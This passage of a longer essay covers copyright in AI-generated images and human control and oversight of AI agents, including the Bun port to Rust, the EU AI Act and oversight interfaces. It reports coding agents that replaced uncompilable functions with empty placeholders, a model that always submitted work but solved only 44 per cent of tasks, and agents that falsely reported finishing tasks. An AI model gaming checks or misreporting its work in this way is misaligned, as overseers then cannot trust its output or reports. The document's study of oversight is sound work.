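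Several commenters on the U.S. Copyright Office's plans pointed out that other artists also accept chance. Jackson Pollock could not determine exactly where his paint would land, and a wildlife photographer may leave a camera running without knowing which animal will walk past. The Office replied that the person's degree of control matters, not whether they can foresee the result. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of the paint, and carried out those choices with his own body. The photographer chose the location, angle and exposure.

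This reply works well for Pollock but less well for photography. In *Harney v. Sony* (2013), which the Office cites, the court held that copyright in a photograph of a man carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. By the same logic, someone who writes a prompt might own the details she specified even if the model supplied the rest. If the illustrator asks for a fox in bed under a striped blanket, with three paper boats on the windowsill and a crutch leaning against a toy lighthouse, and gets all of it, the combination surely owes something to her.

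The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author of the output. The Office accepts that such a prompt could contain expressive elements, but says the prompt does not control how the system processes them. This argument is strong for everything the illustrator left out of her prompt, but weaker for the paper boats, which she asked for and received.

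The comparison with dice has also drawn criticism. The National Law Review points out that many artists make accidents part of their work. Allen makes a similar argument based on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which a court remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting variation as his own. The Office replies that the accident was the copyist's own, and that nobody becomes the author of someone else's expression by approving it. Allen would say that the expression was already his. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* notes that he compares using Midjourney to using a camera. Whether he can adopt an accident therefore depends on whether he was already making the picture, which his argument was meant to establish.

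The Office acknowledges that the answer could change if users could steer the models better. In the experiments with ten image models from 2022 to 2024, people often failed to reproduce a picture the model had made, which supports the Office's view of the tools it examined. The Office's brief expressly sets aside the newer models, released from early 2025, that can edit a picture on request. Allen could only accept or reject a whole image. If the illustrator can now type "make the blanket plain" and everything else stays the same, her instruction works much like one of Keirsey's edits. It would be odd to protect a series of such changes when she selects the blanket by drawing a box around it but not when she selects it by name.

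Improvements in image models could also weaken a user's claim to copyright. The Copyright Office expects that automatic rewriting of prompts may reduce users' control. A model that correctly predicts what a user would like makes better pictures but leaves the user fewer decisions.

### China, Europe and other countries

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in *Li v. Liu* (2023), an infringement case about a picture made with Stable Diffusion. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Chinese court also accepted that an author must be human, but it held that the man who generated the picture was its author because his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own intellectual achievement and personal expression. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

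The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat a revision. The Office sees it as another random draw, while the Beijing court accepts that it can be evidence of a person's choices. Either description may be right, depending on how the person works. If the illustrator keeps the same seed, she can see what each change of wording did, but she learns much less if she changes the seed as well. A court cannot tell these cases apart by counting prompts, so it needs a record of what changed between one picture and the next.

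Guidelines published in Japan in 2024 list factors that include the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the selection from several outputs, and any later corrections by hand. The US Copyright Office largely dismisses the number of attempts and the selection from outputs. Korean guidance is closer to the American position and protects only the parts that a person has changed, or a creative arrangement of the outputs.

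European Union member states agreed in answers to a 2024 questionnaire that a generated work may qualify for copyright only if the human input was significant. This leaves open whether 624 prompts would be significant. A Czech court held that an AI tool cannot be the author of a work but, like Thaler's case in the United States, the ruling does not settle whether prompting can make a person the author.

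### Intent, predictability and answerability

American law gives less weight to intent than Akten or Cao does. The Copyright Office would treat both versions of the workshop picture as prompting and would not consider the illustrator the author of the generated picture in either, although she had reasons for her choices in one and drifted in the other. If she had instead regenerated dozens of separate areas, she might own the arrangement in both versions, even if her only reason in one was polish. Copyright requires only a little creativity, and the author's reasons need not be good or even conscious. This makes it easier to administer than Cao's conditions, but it does not distinguish the version in which her reasons shaped the picture from the one in which she drifted.

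The legal test also differs from Akten's condition in that predicting a model's output is neither sufficient for authorship nor always necessary. If Allen did learn which instructions Midjourney would follow, he partly met Akten's condition, but the Copyright Office considers this insufficient unless he also determined the image's expression. Kashtanova may have had no idea how the model would render the roses, but still owns the copyright in the drawing where it remains visible.

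Tracing concerns who can answer for a work, and a person can answer for a work without owning any of it. If the fox frightens a child, the illustrator cannot excuse herself by saying that the Office would not register it. The disclaimer Allen refused to make would have separated his contribution from the model's, but it requires only a brief statement such as "new artwork" and does not show what the applicant understood. It therefore contains much less information than the record Loi keeps for his philosophy papers.

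A British statute of 1988 comes closest to making the responsible person the author. If a computer generates a work with no human author, the statute assigns authorship to whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". How this applies to generative AI is uncertain, and the government opened a new consultation on the subject in December 2024. Under the statute, the person who set up the hospital's screen might be the author of every fox it displayed, including those nobody had checked.

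## Generative models that act on a person's behalf

The illustrator can look at a picture of a fox before it goes on the wall. But when a model's output is an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, it has already happened by the time she sees it.

An agent, in the current sense, is a language model connected to tools. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model generates text that specifies a tool and how to use it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer. One request can therefore lead to hundreds of actions that nobody watches, and small risks add up. If each of 200 steps had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be 87 per cent.

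Letting a generative model act on a person's behalf has more in common with using weapons than generating images does. In both cases, some outcomes are plainly wrong, and the machine acts faster than anyone can follow, as missile defences do. *The Controllability Trap* argues that planning, tool use and long periods of independent operation erode meaningful human control over military agents. Agents that write software have the same capabilities.

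### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had suffered from memory errors, many of which the Rust compiler catches before the program runs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result, but he gives unusually exact figures.

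The original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. At two seconds a line, a person would need 27 hours to read one day's worth. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which nearly doubles the reading time. At the busiest times, 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

Sumner read a good deal of the code, but he relied mainly on other methods. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and had the result written down as a guide. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. Two copies of Claude reviewed whatever another copy had written. They saw only the change and were instructed to assume that it was wrong. He also used Bun's existing tests, which work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made about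 1.4 million checks. He merged the port only after every test had passed on every platform and he had made sure that none had been skipped.

These methods controlled different things. The tests controlled behaviour that somebody had thought to check. They missed 19 known regressions, where something that used to work stopped working. In one, a line of Rust looked almost identical to the Zig, but the Rust compiler removes such lines from the version users receive, so a feature failed for them while it still worked for developers. In another, the Rust had a temporary limit of 64 where the original had 2,048. The value was marked in a comment as a stand-in for a later phase, but it stayed in the code, and large projects ran into the lower limit.

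Reading samples of the code would probably not have caught such faults. If each of the 19 came from a single line and Sumner had read a random 5 per cent of the million lines, he would have had a 38 per cent chance of seeing none of them, and he might not have recognised the ones he saw. Sampling is much better at revealing recurring behaviour. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, copies of Claude began replacing functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. If this had affected one function in a hundred, a random check of 300 would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sumner did notice the problem and changed the instructions, and a few hours later it had stopped.

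The placeholders are also evidence about whether the system met the tracking condition. They let the code compile, as instructed, but the reason for the instruction was that Sumner wanted a program that worked. The agents alone did not respond to that reason, but the agents and Sumner together did, because he saw the conflict and his correction changed what they produced. He also wanted his team to be able to maintain the result, so he asked for Rust that closely resembled the old Zig. The new version of Bun, which includes later improvements, fixes 128 bugs found in the old one. On this evidence, the port tracked his main reasons well, though it failed on some details.

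The case for tracing looks even stronger. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, he knew from the false starts how the agents tended to go wrong, and he merged the port when he could have refused. He could not have explained every line, but he understood the port as a whole well enough to take responsibility for it. He did not know what the temporary value of 64 would do, though he had the means to find out.

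Few tasks are as favourable as this one. The old program served as a complete specification, and people had written the tests before any agent worked on the code. Someone who asks for a new program has neither. If the agent also writes the tests, they may repeat any error it made in interpreting the request. The person cannot rely on the agent's own report either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites trials in which one model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44 per cent of the tasks.

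### Control, oversight and teamwork

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", which people often use interchangeably. Control takes place before or during an action, as part of running the system, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and institutions, and often aims to find failures, repair them or discourage new ones. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, as when an alarm prompts someone who can stop the machine to do so.

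Sumner exercised control when he forbade the agents to use certain commands, after several had started interfering with one another's work. Repairing the 19 regressions later was oversight. The tests could count as either. In Manheim and Homewood's factory analogy, a quality inspector who rejects a bad product is exercising control if the inspector is part of the production system, and overseeing the production line if the inspector is outside it. They let managers choose between the two, but want them to record their choice and show that the arrangement works. They also doubt that watching a language model change code in real time is meaningful, because even the developers of a complex program often do not understand what a change will affect. They consider tests and formal guarantees more suitable.

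*On Controllability in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey by Nguyen, O'Sullivan and others, distinguishes causal from normative control, according to Cao. A person has causal control if they can technically change what the system does. Normative control requires the intervention to be informed, justified and made by someone with the proper authority. A cleaner who unplugs the computer running 64 agents has causal control over them but lacks the authority to intervene. An engineer who clicks "approve" without reading has both causal control and authority, but still lacks normative control because the decision is not informed. The distinction makes the role of authority explicit, whereas tracking and tracing leave it mostly implicit.

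Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, question whether the usual model of supervision suits such systems. In that model, which goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience. Monitoring is the weak point, because people who only watch lose track of the situation and their skills decline. In the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of the Rio–Paris flight 447, the operators could not work out what had gone wrong in time to fix it. Organisations may respond by automating more, which makes the next operator even less prepared. Tsamados and colleagues add that people trust a machine more the longer it performs well, that a small change in circumstances can disrupt a fixed division of tasks, and that supervisors tend to focus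 on technical performance and neglect other risks.

They favour teaming, in which control comes from people and machines working together. Conversational models make this more practical because a person can question and redirect them throughout the work. Sumner's three hours of discussion before the port were more like teaming than like a supervisor giving orders. But shared work makes it harder to say whose reasons the result reflects. If the agent proposed half the guide, Sumner's control depends on whether he understood that half and would have rejected a bad proposal. Teaming can keep a person informed, but a test is still needed to establish whether it has.

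### When every step is defensible

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, also start from Sheridan's five steps, but conclude instead that if nobody can monitor an agent closely without giving up the benefit of delegating, people should put more effort into the steps before and after it acts.

Their example is a researcher whose agent handles her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dozens of items an hour. It has a good reason for each refusal, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But by the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are her own students, who tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar. Say collaborators ask three weeks ahead, when her calendar is 30 per cent full, and students ask the day before, when it is 90 per cent full.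 An agent that declines every request for a taken slot will then refuse three collaborators in ten and nine students in ten, even though it applies the same rule to everybody. It has followed its instructions but defeated her commitment to teaching, which is a distal reason. Confidentiality can fail in the same way if the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a plausible reason.

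Baum and colleagues want the researcher to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule applies, and when it must ask her. She cannot list everything in advance, and does not have to. After each period she inspects the agent's conduct as a whole, finds commitments she had never put into words, such as giving priority to students, and adds them to the agenda. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, writing the agenda is control and only the inspection is oversight.

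For this to work, the software has to meet three requirements. It must preserve the agenda as a set of reasons that can outweigh one another, rather than reduce it to a flat list of rules. The researcher must be able to compare long stretches of the agent's activity with the agenda, which she could not do if she had to read a million explanations. Her revisions must also take effect reliably, and soon enough to matter. Sumner's port largely met these requirements. The guide was his agenda, the empty functions revealed a gap in it, and one change of wording closed the gap within hours.

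This account also offers an answer to Veluwenkamp's objection that a good reason may belong to everyone and so cannot identify the person in control. Baum and colleagues argue that the researcher's reasons come from her roles. She has to protect her students' time because she is their supervisor. The answer works for jobs, but they accept that it limits the account to people who have such a role. It would cover an illustrator working for a hospital, but hardly someone who makes pictures for her own pleasure.

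On their account, the researcher must answer for harm the agent causes if it was her role to prevent it, even if she made no mistake, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. To answer means to justify or excuse what happened, and she deserves blame only if she can do neither. If the agent ignored a sound agenda because of how the company built it, the company is fully answerable as well. This ensures that somebody owes the neglected student an explanation, but not that anyone had control, since a researcher whose agent disregards her agenda is just as answerable as one whose agent follows it.

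Baum and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that nobody should use high-risk agents until the software meets the requirements. They doubt it does yet, citing a study in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They also admit that agendas and inspection records can give the appearance of control without providing it. They propose a standard for judging such arrangements but have not tested whether people who write agendas control their agents any better.

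### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants. Image models and tools for porting programs would not normally count as high-risk. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments under which it would apply from December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

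The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

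This is stricter than tracking and tracing in one respect, because it requires that someone be able to stop the machine once it is running. The philosopher Wood would consider that requirement a fault, because he thinks limits set in advance can be enough.

In other respects the law requires less. If the researcher's agent came under Article 14, she could understand it, override any refusal and press the stop button, but the agent could still turn her students away, because the article does not explicitly require the system to respond to the purpose of the work. Baum and colleagues argue that the article implicitly requires more, because oversight has to be effective and they think oversight of agents cannot be effective without an agenda and inspection of the whole pattern. Their interpretation is reasonable, but they leave several legal questions open.

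The Act also requires the developer to make oversight possible and the user organisation to appoint the overseer. This division is practical, but it allows one party to understand the system while another is responsible for it, which the tracing condition was meant to rule out. The duty to appoint competent people may prevent this, depending on how much the developer tells them about the system.

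### Approving steps or approving goals

If a cautious organisation requires a person to approve everything an agent does, that person may have too little time to judge each action. During the port of Bun, the agents saved 6,502 separate changes. If Sumner had approved each one, working eight-hour days, he would have had 49 seconds per change, and about five seconds in the busiest hour, when the agents saved 695. He would have been like the person who presses "fire" when the computer indicates it. Worse, the record would have shown 6,502 human approvals, and he would probably have taken the blame for any errors he let through.

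Approving only the goal has the opposite weakness, because a goal can leave out requirements that matter. Sumner gives the prompt "Rewrite Bun in Rust. Don't make any mistakes" as an example of what he did not do. The prompt states the goal correctly, but it omits the requirement that the team be able to read the result, and the team would not learn from it that an agent had emptied a function to make it compile. The researcher's goal of a well-kept calendar is also incomplete, since the researcher could have one and never see a student again.

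A common compromise is to match the degree of human control to the risk. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would leave routine tasks to the machine, have a person supervise tasks of moderate risk, and reserve high-risk decisions for people. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one type of action at a time, so that a good record of fixing spelling mistakes would not qualify it to delete a database. Jarmak also asks for proof that an approval step can change what happens, because in some systems the software can carry out a change even after a reviewer rejects it.

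*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies six interface features that could support meaningful human control. Each has a weakness that a designer would have to address.

| Feature | What the person can do | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | Follow the agent's steps | The stated reasoning may not match what drives the agent |
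| Interruption and takeover | Stop the agent or do a step by hand | Stopping can leave an action half finished |
| Watch mode | Supervise sensitive tasks directly | The person may not be paying attention |
| Custom rules | Decide when the agent must ask | The rules may be ambiguous |
| Editable memory | Correct what the agent has stored about them | The setting may be hard to find |
| A visible sandbox (a closed-off area for the agent's work) | See where the agent can act | Few products show whether the sandbox still holds |

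Grading single actions by risk would not have helped the researcher's students, because declining one meeting is low-risk. The harm came from repeated refusals, which she could see only by adding them up. Requiring approval therefore works best for actions that are serious on their own and hard to undo. Harms that accumulate need regular inspection by a person who is willing to change the instructions. The researcher could have the agent ask before it sends anyone an unpublished manuscript but let it decline ordinary requests, and she could count every Friday how many students it had turned away.
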